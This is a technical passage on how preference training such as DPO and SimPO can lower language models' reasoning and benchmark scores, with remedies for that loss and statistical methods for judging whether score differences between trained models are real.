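### Checks to run beside it

Faria and Smith use GSM8K and MATH-500 alongside tests of knowledge, truthfulness and instruction following. A reasonable minimum for a preference-training experiment is MMLU, a code test and IFEval.

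MMLU covers 57 subjects with four-option questions, so it mainly tests knowledge. The software can either have the model write a letter or compare the probabilities the model gives to the four letters. For Qwen3 14B, Verma got 77.2% with the first method and 21.1% with the second, because the software looked for the letter in the wrong place in a chat-formatted prompt. The gap was 12.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 for Mistral 7B. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* found that different implementations of MMLU ranked the models differently.

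Code tests such as HumanEval run the model's program against a set of checks, so they don't need a judge either. A mathematics score can't replace a code test. When Verma compared Qwen3 14B with a compressed copy, the copy scored 0.6 points higher on GSM8K and 3.0 points lower on HumanEval. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the drop amounts to five programs, and a compressed Mistral model showed no such loss.

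**IFEval** can help explain a drop in mathematics scores. In *zip2zip++*, compressed models lost points on IFEval and stopped using the required answer format, although many of their answers were correct. If GSM8K and IFEval scores both fall after preference training, the answer-extraction rule is the first thing to check.

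## When preference training damages reasoning and what prevents it

Preference training sometimes lowers a model's scores on tasks that have little to do with the preferences. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, made "alignment tax" the usual name for this. After they trained GPT-3 with PPO, it did worse on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing pretraining text into the PPO updates greatly reduced these drops in score.

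In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic found that preference training made small models worse on many tests. Their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on tests without worked examples and held steady on tests with them. Most comparisons of DPO-type methods use models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Because these models learned from far more text than the 2022 models, the earlier results don't predict whether they will get worse.

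### Nine methods on one model

Meng and colleagues report the most complete set of before-and-after scores, from six tests on models trained with nine methods. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, with the methods ordered by chat score. RRHF and SLiC-HF are older methods that train a model to rank responses.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) | Average of six tests (%) |
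|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0 | 68.7 | 67.1 | 66.9 |
| SLiC-HF | 26.9 | 66.6 | 66.4 | 67.1 |
| ORPO | 28.5 | 64.6 | 66.4 | 66.9 |
| CPO | 28.9 | 67.4 | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| RRHF | 31.3 | 66.1 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| KTO | 33.1 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 66.3 |
| IPO | 35.6 | 58.2 | 66.5 | 65.4 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 49.8 | 66.9 | 65.9 |
| R-DPO | 41.1 | 43.9 | 66.7 | 65.2 |
| SimPO | 44.7 | 50.7 | 65.6 | 65.3 |

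The three methods with the best chat scores lost between 18 and 25 points on GSM8K. The four with the smallest chat gains lost at most about four points. MMLU scores changed by less than 1.5 points under every method.

Averaging scores across six tests hides nearly all of this damage. R-DPO lost 24.8 points on GSM8K, which lowers the average by only 4.1 points. More than half of that was offset by a gain of 8.7 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and by smaller gains on three other tests. The result was a harmless-looking drop of 1.7 points in the average.

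The average benchmark score can rise even when math reasoning gets worse. In the Base setup with Llama 3 8B, SimPO lowered GSM8K accuracy from 46.3% to 31.5%, but a 14.1-point gain on TruthfulQA nearly offset the loss, and the average rose by 1.1 points.

The other starting models show how much the result depends on more than the method:

| GSM8K (%) | Mistral 7B, Base | Mistral 7B, Instruct | Llama 3 8B, Base |
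|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.1 | 40.5 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 21.8 | 40.3 | 38.7 |
| SimPO | 22.2 | 35.3 | 31.5 |
| KTO | 38.5 | 38.8 | 39.0 |
| ORPO | 42.2 | 36.9 | 50.0 |

KTO raised one model's score by ten points but lowered Llama 3 Instruct's by nearly twelve. DPO lowered Llama 3 Instruct's score by 19 points and only slightly reduced Mistral Instruct's.

### Does the prompt format explain the loss?

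Meng and colleagues suggest several causes, including the training data, the training settings and a mismatch between the chat template and the test's prompt. Their later experiments give a partial check on the mismatch. They tested Llama 3 8B Instruct and a SimPO version of it, with five worked examples in the prompt and with none. The SimPO model appears to be the same one in both tests, since its length-controlled win rate is 53.7% each time.

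| | GSM8K, five examples (%) | GSM8K, no examples (%) | MMLU, five examples (%) | MMLU, no examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.7 | 78.5 | 67.1 | 61.7 |
| After SimPO | 55.7 | 57.4 | 66.5 | 54.9 |

Without the five-example prompt, the loss grew from 13 points to 21, which suggests that the prompt did not cause it. MMLU scores, which seemed unaffected with five examples, fell by almost seven points without them.

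Format can still change the size of a reported loss. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports 55.5% on GSM8K for DPO in the Llama 3 Base setup, whereas Meng and colleagues report 38.7%. Both report a length-controlled win rate of 18.2% for that model, so they may well have tested the same checkpoint. The 17-point gap is about as large as most of the losses discussed here. Unless a study counts the answers that could not be read, part of any drop it reports may come from failures to extract the answer.

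The same paper has a cleaner comparison because both results come from its own tests. DPO and α-DPO, a variant that sets a different required margin for each preference pair, had nearly equal win rates on Llama 3 Base, at 18.2% and 18.3%, but their GSM8K scores were 55.5% and 45.4%.

### Does chat data without mathematics explain it?

A model might lose a skill because its preference training data leaves that skill out. Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun is Half Done*, trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with DPO on data about helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty that included no mathematics or code. Its chat score rose, while its scores on GSM8K and HumanEval fell. These results fit the explanation, but they did not train a second model with mathematics in the data, so the experiment can't show that the omission caused the loss.

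Other results show that such data doesn't always cause a loss. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, trained two models on UltraChat and then on UltraFeedback with DPO. They put the preference training into one added layer, which let them vary its strength afterwards. At each token, they computed the model's raw scores for the next token with and without the layer, then combined them:

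$$\text{score} = \lambda \cdot \text{score}_{\text{with}} + (1-\lambda)\cdot \text{score}_{\text{without}}$$

Setting λ = 0 gives the SFT model, λ = 1 gives the DPO model, and λ > 1 exaggerates the effect of DPO training.

| λ | Qwen 2.5 7B, win rate (%) | Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, win rate (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 82.2 | 3.1 | 57.0 |
| 0.5 | 14.2 | 77.8 | 12.2 | 60.1 |
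| 1 | 25.7 | 72.7 | 20.5 | 60.7 |
| 1.5 | 30.7 | 69.0 | 22.0 | 57.9 |
| 2 | 31.0 | 65.5 | 20.9 | 54.7 |

The win rates are length-controlled. Qwen's mathematics performance fell steadily as the chat training got stronger, while Llama's rose slightly before falling. Both models were trained on the same preference data, so its lack of mathematics can't be the whole explanation. However, the researchers tuned β and the learning rate, and may have chosen different values for the two models.

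Zhu and colleagues make a similar argument about conversation. At higher λ, Qwen did worse on the second turn of MT-Bench. In one case, after a puzzle about parked cars, the second turn asked for the car colours in order, and the model listed popular car colours instead. They attribute the decline to UltraFeedback, which has only single-turn prompts. But ordinary DPO, which trained all the weights on the same data, raised Qwen's second-turn score from 7.0 to 7.8. The decline therefore seems to have come at least partly from training only a single added layer.

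### Likelihood displacement

In likelihood displacement, preference training makes the chosen response less likely. This can happen with DPO because the loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios, $d_c - d_r$.

The gradient can also cause it. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights. For one pair, a small step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

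$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\beta\, w\,(g_c - g_r), \qquad w = \sigma\big(-\beta(d_c - d_r)\big)$$

To first order, the log-probabilities then change by

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_c) = \eta\beta w\,\big(\|g_c\|^2 - g_c \cdot g_r\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_r) = \eta\beta w\,\big(g_c \cdot g_r - \|g_r\|^2\big)$$

The gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities grows by $\eta\beta w\,\|g_c - g_r\|^2$, which is never negative, so the loss falls as intended. But the chosen response becomes less likely whenever $g_c \cdot g_r$ exceeds $\|g_c\|^2$. Suppose the chosen and rejected gradients have lengths 2 and 4 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, so their dot product is 6.4. In units of $\eta\beta w$, the chosen log-probability changes by 4 − 6.4 = −2.4 and the rejected one by 6.4 − 16 = −9.6. Both fall, but the gap widens by 7.2.

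This happens only when the two responses affect the weights in similar ways and the rejected response has the larger gradient. Pairs of mathematics solutions can easily meet the first condition. Meng and colleagues give the example of "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5", which differ by one token. Lowering the probability of the wrong solution then also lowers the probability of most of the reasoning it shares with the right one. The second condition becomes more likely during training, because the gradient of a token's log-probability tends to grow as the token becomes less likely.

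When training lowers the probability of preferred responses, other responses become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2025), Razin, Malladi and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. This displacement does less harm when the probability moves to other good responses.

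SimPO's loss also depends only on a difference, in this case between the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses. When Meng and colleagues raised the required margin, the average likelihood of the chosen responses fell. They suggest that displacement may have caused the lower GSM8K scores, but they did not measure the likelihood of correct solutions to the test problems.

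The reference model can also cause training on a mathematics pair to nearly stop while the model is still more likely to write the wrong answer. Yuan and colleagues describe a pair in which the rejected response has a higher log-probability than the chosen one, by 3 nats under the reference model and by 1 nat under the model in training. The loss depends on the difference between these gaps, which is 2 nats in favour of the chosen response, so with β = 1 the pair's weight in the gradient has already dropped to 0.12.

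### Damage when the chosen responses stay likely

In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan tested Qwen3.5-4B after preference training that kept the chosen responses likely. The loss combined a length-normalised form of DPO with a fine-tuning term on the chosen response. The training data were 549 pairs of responses about company filings. Most pairs contrasted a long, specific analysis with a shortened one that lacked the figures and dates, and the rest contrasted a correct tool call with one that named the wrong tool.

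Three tasks each had 160 items with exact answers, which a program checked. Yuan trained with eight random seeds and decided in advance that a change of up to five points would count as no meaningful loss.

| Task | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three fields from a filing | 97.5 | 97.0 | −0.6 |
| Write a tool call | 98.8 | 95.2 | −3.5 |
| Sort a request into one of five categories | 93.8 | 63.6 | −30.2 |

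Extraction passed the equivalence test. The tool-call task narrowly failed it because one of its confidence intervals reached −5.3. Sorting got much worse on every seed, with final scores between 49% and 77%.

The chosen responses stayed about as likely as before, and at least 96% of the growth in the margin came from making the rejected responses less likely. Serious damage can therefore occur even when the chosen responses don't become less likely, and a fine-tuning term doesn't always prevent that damage. Yuan had no run without the term, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the term helped.

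The correct answers to the test items became less likely, by 0.15 nats per token for extraction, 1.04 for tool calls and 1.47 for sorting. Tasks with larger drops in likelihood also lost more points, but not in proportion. The drop for tool calls was about 70% of the drop for sorting, yet tool calls lost only a ninth as many points, perhaps because their fixed structure leaves the model fewer ways to make a mistake.

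Format errors explain a minority of the damage to sorting. At the end of training, 10.6% of outputs were invalid, often because the model had invented a category in the right style, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. Another 25.8% named a real category that was wrong. On extraction, by contrast, a strict scoring rule would have falsely indicated damage. Partway through training, the model scored 61.6% under the strict rule but 98.8% under a rule that treated "Item 1" and "1" as the same answer.

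Yuan suggests that performance fell most on sorting because its one-label answers are least like the long analyses in the training pairs. Three tasks are too few to test this, and none of them involves mathematics.

### Models that lost little or nothing

The clearest case is Gemma 2 9B. Meng and colleagues had it write its own responses to the UltraFeedback prompts, ranked them with ArmoRM and trained on the results, much as they had done with Llama 3:

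| Model | Length-controlled win rate (%) | GSM8K, no examples (%) | MMLU, no examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B before training | 51.1 | 87.4 | 72.7 |
| DPO | 67.8 | 88.5 | 72.2 |
| SimPO, learning rate $6\times10^{-7}$ | 71.7 | 88.3 | 72.2 |
| SimPO, learning rate $8\times10^{-7}$ | 72.4 | 88.0 | 72.2 |
| SimPO, learning rate $10^{-6}$ | 71.0 | 87.4 | 71.5 |

This model's win rate rose by about 20 points with no drop in its mathematics score, even at the learning rate that lowered Llama 3's score by 21 points. GSM8K is fairly easy for this model, so a harder benchmark might have revealed a small loss, but GSM8K would have shown a drop as large as Llama 3's. Meng and colleagues suspect that an underlying difference between the two models explains the results, but they do not identify it.

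In a second case, DPO raised Mistral 7B Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 17.1% to 26.8%, while the model's GSM8K score fell by 0.2 points.

Safety training can also do almost no damage to a model's other abilities. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two chat models with DPO on 10,000 safety examples. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct lost 0.1 points on MMLU and 1.1 on IFEval, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lost 4.9 and 26.1 points. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B got worse and Llama 3.1 8B improved. Zhu and colleagues started from pretrained versions and used chat data, so the two experiments don't contradict each other, but together they show that neither model family is immune to such losses.

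### Training less

The simplest remedy is to change the model less. The full learning-rate results for Llama 3 8B Instruct show how much this can achieve. Meng and colleagues measured GSM8K without worked examples:

| SimPO learning rate | Length-controlled win rate (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| $4\times10^{-7}$ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
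| $10^{-6}$ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

At $5\times10^{-7}$, the model achieved two thirds of the largest chat gain while losing 1.5 points on GSM8K. Gaining the last nine points of win rate lowered its mathematics score by almost 20 points.

The learning rate may also explain some of the variation in SimPO's results across the four main starting models. SimPO lost 5 to 6 points on the two Mistral models, trained at $3\times10^{-7}$ and $5\times10^{-7}$, 15 points on Llama 3 Base at $6\times10^{-7}$, and 18 points on Llama 3 Instruct at $10^{-6}$. The models and data also differed, so this is only suggestive.

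Adjusting λ in Zhu and colleagues' experiment allows a similar choice without retraining. For Qwen, λ = 0.5 halved the loss in mathematics performance but gave up a little over half of the chat gain, so it shifted the balance between the two without improving the trade-off.

### Adding a fine-tuning term

Adding a fine-tuning term, $-\lambda \log \pi(y_c)$, to the loss addresses displacement directly, because lowering the log-probabilities of both responses by the same amount then increases the loss. Here λ is the weight of the term.

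Meng and colleagues added the term to SimPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Five-shot GSM8K accuracy rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, compared with 68.7% before preference training, but the length-controlled win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%. Adding the term therefore recovered about two thirds of the lost GSM8K accuracy and removed nearly half of the gain in win rate from preference training.

SLiC-HF, ORPO, CPO and RRHF all include such a term. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, they had the smallest mathematics losses in the first table but also the smallest chat gains, so the term may protect reasoning partly by limiting how much the model learns from the preferences. The term does not always prevent damage. RRHF lowered Mistral Base's GSM8K score from 28.1% to 4.8%, the worst result in the set.

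Lowering the learning rate to $5\times10^{-7}$ gave a higher win rate (44.6%) than adding the term, with a smaller measured loss on GSM8K. The GSM8K prompts differed, so the losses aren't strictly comparable. Still, a paper that proposes a remedy for the alignment tax should compare it with a lower learning rate.

### Pairs of correct and wrong solutions

Preference training can also improve a model's mathematics if the pairs are solutions to math problems. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), Pang, Yuan and colleagues had a model write many solutions to each training problem. They paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that did not, trained with DPO plus a fine-tuning term on the correct solution, and repeated the cycle with the new model. Llama 2 70B Chat rose from 55.6% to 81.6% on GSM8K. They found the fine-tuning term crucial, as expected from the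 displacement argument when pairs share much of their text.

Whether DPO helps may depend on the model's size. In Li's experiments, which also used pairs from attempts at GSM8K problems, the DPO model outperformed the SFT model at 7 billion parameters but did worse at 1.5 billion.

### Selecting the pairs

In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) looked for properties of preference pairs that predict damage. They split Anthropic's HH data into five equal groups by one property at a time and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each group. They then averaged the drop in its scores across MMLU, IFEval, HumanEval, GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

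The starting model's preference between the two responses mattered most. Kim and colleagues measured it as the difference between the responses' average log-probabilities per token. Training on pairs with a difference near zero lowered scores by 0.1 points, and training on those with the most extreme differences lowered them by 3.5. When the margin is wide, the model learns little from a pair it already orders correctly and must change a lot to reverse one it orders wrongly. Pairs whose responses differed greatly in length also lowered scores more, by 2.2 points compared with 0.4 for pairs with responses of similar length.

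Their method, BALIGN, combines these two measures with a third, the overlap in vocabulary between a pair and a sample of general test data, and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest combined risk. The table shows the results for training on harmlessness:

| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B, general loss (points) | Llama 3.1 8B, preference gain (points) | Qwen 2.5 7B, general loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
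| All | 5.42 | 8.67 | 1.49 |
| Random 5% | 1.08 | 7.00 | 0.70 |
| BALIGN's 5% | 0.93 | 10.82 | 0.13 |

For Llama, training on a random 5% of the data removed four fifths of the reasoning loss, so most of the protection came from using less data. Selecting the data carefully mainly increased the preference gain. However, that gain was measured as the increase in the share of held-out pairs that the model orders correctly, and a win rate would have been more convincing.

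### Projecting the gradient

Sun and colleagues remove the part of each safety update that would harm other abilities. They first compute gradients on small samples of general data, 100 to 200 examples for each ability they want to protect. From these they build a set of perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix $U$, and subtract the part of the safety gradient $g$ that lies along them:

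$$\tilde{g} = g - U U^{\top} g$$

Suppose a model has two weights, the safety gradient is (3, 4), and the gradient on general data points along (1, 0). The projected gradient is (0, 4). A small step along it leaves the general loss unchanged to first order. With the same learning rate, the safety loss still falls, but 16/25 as fast as before.

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) similarly describes the alignment tax in geometric terms, as the part of the safety direction that lies within the space of directions that matter for capabilities. If the safety direction is perpendicular to that space, there is no tax.

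Results for safety training on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were good. StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests:

| Training | IFEval (%) | MMLU (%) | StrongReject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 71.1 | 56.6 |
| DPO | 41.2 | 66.2 | 97.7 |
| DPO with 10,000 general examples mixed in | 64.5 | 71.4 | 57.3 |
| DPO with projection | 63.8 | 71.6 | 85.9 |

Mixing in general data restored the lost abilities but eliminated the safety gain. Projection preserved most of the abilities and most of the gain. Supervised fine-tuning took 1 hour 49 minutes by itself, 2 hours 56 minutes with projection, and just over 4 hours with general data mixed in.

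The protection covers only the abilities represented in the reference data, and only for small steps. For Qwen, a direction computed from helpfulness data alone did little to restore factual recall, while one computed from truthfulness data restored most of it. The directions also go out of date, so Sun and colleagues recompute them every five steps during DPO. Their main comparison includes no mathematics test, so it is stronger evidence about instruction following than about reasoning.

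### Leaving the large model's weights alone

Song and colleagues avoid training the large model. A small DPO-trained model begins each response, and the large pretrained model takes over once it assigns the draft's recent tokens an average probability of at least 0.8. With this method, Llama 3.1 70B's length-controlled win rate rose from 2.5% to 23.7%, and its GSM8K score went from 82.3% to 82.5%. Gemma 2 27B gained three points on GSM8K.

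The small model had lost mathematical ability during its preference training, but this did little harm because the large model usually took over early on mathematics problems. The method is not a direct replacement for DPO on a finished chat model, because it requires two models at run time and its chat scores start from pretrained models that could barely chat.

### Reasoning models and scores after each stage

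Models that write long reasoning before they answer can also lose accuracy by reasoning less. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned an added layer in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on short solutions. The model's average response on MATH-500 shrank from 3,667 tokens to 440, and its accuracy fell from 87.8% to 70.4%. On AIME 2024, accuracy fell from 51.7% to 11.3%. This was supervised training meant to shorten responses, but preference pairs that favour brief answers could have a similar effect.

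Shortening a model's reasoning doesn't always lower its accuracy. With a different method, the same researchers cut the length of the 1.5-billion-parameter version's output by 55%, and its MATH-500 score rose from 80.2% to 81.4%. A before-and-after test on a reasoning model should therefore report response length alongside accuracy.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Safety Tax* that fine-tuning large reasoning models on safety data made them safer but lowered their reasoning accuracy. They used supervised examples, so the result doesn't show what preference training would do.

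Open training pipelines publish a score after each stage, so readers can see where reasoning scores fell. The Allen Institute for AI reports separate scores for Olmo 3, its family of open models, after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's AIME score rose after DPO. Each DPO pair contrasted a response from a strong model with one from a much weaker model.

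## Deciding whether a difference in scores is real

Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 50.7% on GSM8K after SimPO training and 49.8% after DPO training. The gap is 12 problems out of 1,319, and a different set of equally good problems could easily have put DPO ahead. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary from one such set to another.

### The standard error of a percentage

Suppose a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem drawn at random from the kind the test contains. Each problem then scores 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of $p(1-p)$. Adding up $n$ independent scores multiplies the variance by $n$. Dividing the total by $n$ to get an average divides the variance by $n^2$, which leaves $p(1-p)/n$. The standard error is the square root:

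$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. For a model that scores 50%:

| Test | Items | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.4 | 47.3 to 52.7 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 2.2 | 45.6 to 54.4 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 3.9 | 42.3 to 57.7 |
| AIME, one year | 30 | 9.1 | 32.1 to 67.9 |

Halving the error takes four times as many questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, justifies the formula by treating the questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set.

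The AlpacaEval 2 judge gives a probability for each prompt rather than marking it right or wrong, so the standard error is the standard deviation of those probabilities divided by $\sqrt{n}$. The percentage formula would overstate it. For SimPO's raw win rate of 40.5% on Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meng and colleagues report 1.4 points, while the formula gives 1.7. They label their figure a standard deviation, but it is almost certainly a standard error, because single judgments vary by tens of points.

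The usual confidence interval is also reliable only when a benchmark has many items. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that it is usually far too narrow on small benchmarks and recommends Bayesian and other alternatives. For example, if a model solves none of 30 AIME problems, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a model that can solve 10% of such problems would fail all 30 about 4% of the time.

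Related items cause a similar error because they carry less information than the same number of independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. MT-Bench has smaller groups, with 160 grades from 80 conversations, so the conversation is the right unit for calculating its standard error.

### Comparing two models item by item

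If two models answer different questions, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2}$. If they answer the same questions, that figure is usually too large. Both models tend to fail the hard problems, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference between them.

A paired comparison uses this by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each problem. Let $a$ be the number of problems that only model A solves and $b$ the number that only model B solves. Then

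$$\text{difference} = \frac{a-b}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{a+b-\frac{(a-b)^2}{n}}$$

In an invented example, model A solves 700 GSM8K problems and model B solves 660, a lead of 3.0 points. The unpaired standard error is 1.9 points, so the interval runs from −0.8 to +6.8. The paired result depends on how much the two sets of solved problems overlap:

| | Similar models | Dissimilar models |
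|---|---|---|
| Both solve | 600 | 400 |
| Only A solves | 100 | 300 |
| Only B solves | 60 | 260 |
| Neither solves | 559 | 359 |
| Paired standard error (points) | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 95% interval (points) | +1.2 to +4.9 | −0.5 to +6.5 |

The same total scores can show a clear lead if two models succeed and fail on mostly the same problems, but not if their results differ on many of them. Readers therefore need a paper's results for each problem to calculate the paired error.

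You can also check the first column by hand. The models disagree on 160 problems. If they were equally good, each would win about 80 of these, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{160}/2$, or 6.3. Model A's 100 wins are 3.2 standard deviations above 80. With only a few disagreements, an exact binomial test is safer.

When a paper publishes only total scores, the standard error of one model's score can serve as a rough estimate of the paired standard error of the difference between two models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the two are usually close. On GSM8K, the standard error is about 1.4 points for scores near 50%, so a lead needs to be about 2.7 points to be distinguishable from noise. SimPO's lead of 0.9 points over DPO falls well short. SimPO's 18-point drop from the starting model is more than nine standard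 errors even without pairing.

### The bootstrap intervals on Arena-Hard

A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in a win rate by resampling the judge's verdicts. A program draws verdicts at random, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has as many as the judge gave. It recalculates the win rate, repeats the process many times and reports the interval that holds the middle 95% of the results. Li and colleagues used only 100 rounds when they compared benchmarks, so each end of the interval depends on two or three extreme values.

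Meng and colleagues report these Arena-Hard results for Llama 3 8B Instruct:

| Method | Win rate (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 33.8 | 32.0 to 35.9 |
| R-DPO | 33.1 | 30.9 to 35.3 |
| DPO | 32.6 | 30.3 to 34.8 |
| IPO | 30.5 | 28.4 to 32.8 |

Dividing the width of each interval by 3.92 gives standard errors of about 1.0 for SimPO and 1.1 for R-DPO. The difference between their scores is 0.7 points with an unpaired standard error of 1.5, so the interval for the difference runs from −2.2 to +3.6. The test doesn't show which method is better. It doesn't show that they are equal either, since a real three-point lead for SimPO would fit the data.

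The correct check is whether the interval for the difference between two scores includes zero. Whether the scores' own intervals overlap is not a reliable test. SimPO's interval also overlaps IPO's, but their scores differ by 3.3 points, or 2.2 standard errors, which would normally count as significant.

The published intervals are probably too narrow. For a score of 33.8%, the standard formula for a percentage gives a standard error of 2.1 points with 500 independent verdicts and 1.5 with 1,000, but SimPO's is 1.0. Ties would lower these figures, but they would explain the gap only if about half of the 1,000 verdicts were ties. A likelier cause is the resampling, which treats the two verdicts on each prompt as independent. Arena-Hard also counts a strong preference as three wins, and if the program enters these as three separate verdicts, the sample looks much larger than it is. Resampling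 whole prompts would fix both problems. With a standard error of 2.1 for each method, SimPO's lead over IPO would no longer be significant in an unpaired comparison.

On MT-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo gave a grade of 7.0 to five of the nine methods applied to this model and between 6.7 and 6.9 to the other four. The model scored 6.9 before training. Assuming that average grades per conversation have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error over 80 conversations is $2/\sqrt{80}$, or 0.22, so the whole range from 6.7 to 7.0 could be due to chance.

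An interval based on one judge's verdicts also doesn't measure how much the scores would change with a different judge. In the original Arena-Hard results for Llama 3 8B Base, the SFT model scored 3.3% and SimPO scored 23.4%. When Qu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge the released checkpoints, the SFT model scored 26.4% and SimPO scored 20.1%. The order reversed even though the two models' intervals did not overlap in either case.

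### Averaging over several answers

When a model answers each item once, its score varies with the choice of test items and with randomness in its answers. Wang calls these data noise and prediction noise, and their variances add. A standard error calculated across items includes both, along with random changes in a judge's verdicts, which Yagubyan found in about one in seven verdicts on close pairs. The standard deviation over repeated runs of the same test leaves out data noise.

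Hochlehnert and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B on AIME 2024 ten times. It averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points across runs. The standard error formula for a percentage gives a total of 8.3 points for one run. Subtracting the variances leaves $\sqrt{8.3^2 - 4.8^2}$, or about 6.7 points, from the choice of problems. Averaging ten runs reduces only the run-to-run variation, so the standard error falls only from 8.3 to about 6.9 points.

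Averaging helps more in a paired comparison, where much of the data noise cancels. Wang compares two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. With one attempt per task, the difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's result over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

Miller considers a test where the model's chance of answering each problem correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Sampling two answers per problem cuts the variance of the model's score by a third and sampling four cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. In his true-or-false example, setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness in the answers but triples the variance between problems, so the total variance is the same as with one random answer per problem.

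He also estimates how large a true difference must be for a statistical test to detect it 80% of the time. With 198 questions and typical assumptions, it must be 13.2 points with one answer per question, or 7.5 points with ten. The same formula gives 19 points for the 30 problems in one year of AIME, with ten answers each. Closely related methods rarely differ by that much, so one year of AIME is a poor way to compare them.

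Hardware and software add variation that these calculations leave out. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points. Switching evaluation software lowered one model from 22.2% to 17.7% and left another at 26.6%. Those figures are averages of only three runs, so chance may explain much of the drop.

Published gains can disappear under a common protocol. Open-RS is a set of models trained with reinforcement learning from DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, and its developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the models and found no statistically significant improvement. The three versions scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the starting model.

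### Training the same method again

A claim that one method beats another is about the methods, but most confidence intervals describe a single trained model. Retraining with a new random seed changes details such as the order of the data and produces a different model. Adding test prompts does not reduce the variation between training runs.

Changing only the random seed used in training can change a model's scores substantially. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in the seed. Scores varied more between these runs than with any change to the data or training recipe in the study, although the language and length of the model's reasoning barely changed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.2 across five seeds on one language-understanding task, a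 standard deviation of about 4.3 points.

Neither study compares preference losses, so these figures can't be applied to DPO and SimPO. The closest evidence is Yuan's eight preference-training runs, whose accuracy on the sorting task differed by up to 28 points. Chat win rates may vary less, but finding out requires repeating the training.

Suppose the standard deviation between training seeds is 2 points. The difference between one run of each method then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points from training alone, so a 4-point lead could easily be luck. Averaging three runs of each method reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 1.6 points.

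### Choosing the best run on the test

Meng and colleagues describe full grids of 12 settings for DPO and 48 for SimPO, which give SimPO more chances of a lucky score. If all the settings are equally good and their scores have independent errors of 1.4 points, the best of 12 will be about 2.3 points too high on average and the best of 48 about 3.1. SimPO would therefore appear 0.8 points better only because more settings were tried.

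The real bias may be smaller, because all the runs answer the same prompts and share some errors. Bootstrapping the winner's verdicts doesn't correct the bias, because it resamples the same verdicts that happened to produce a high score.

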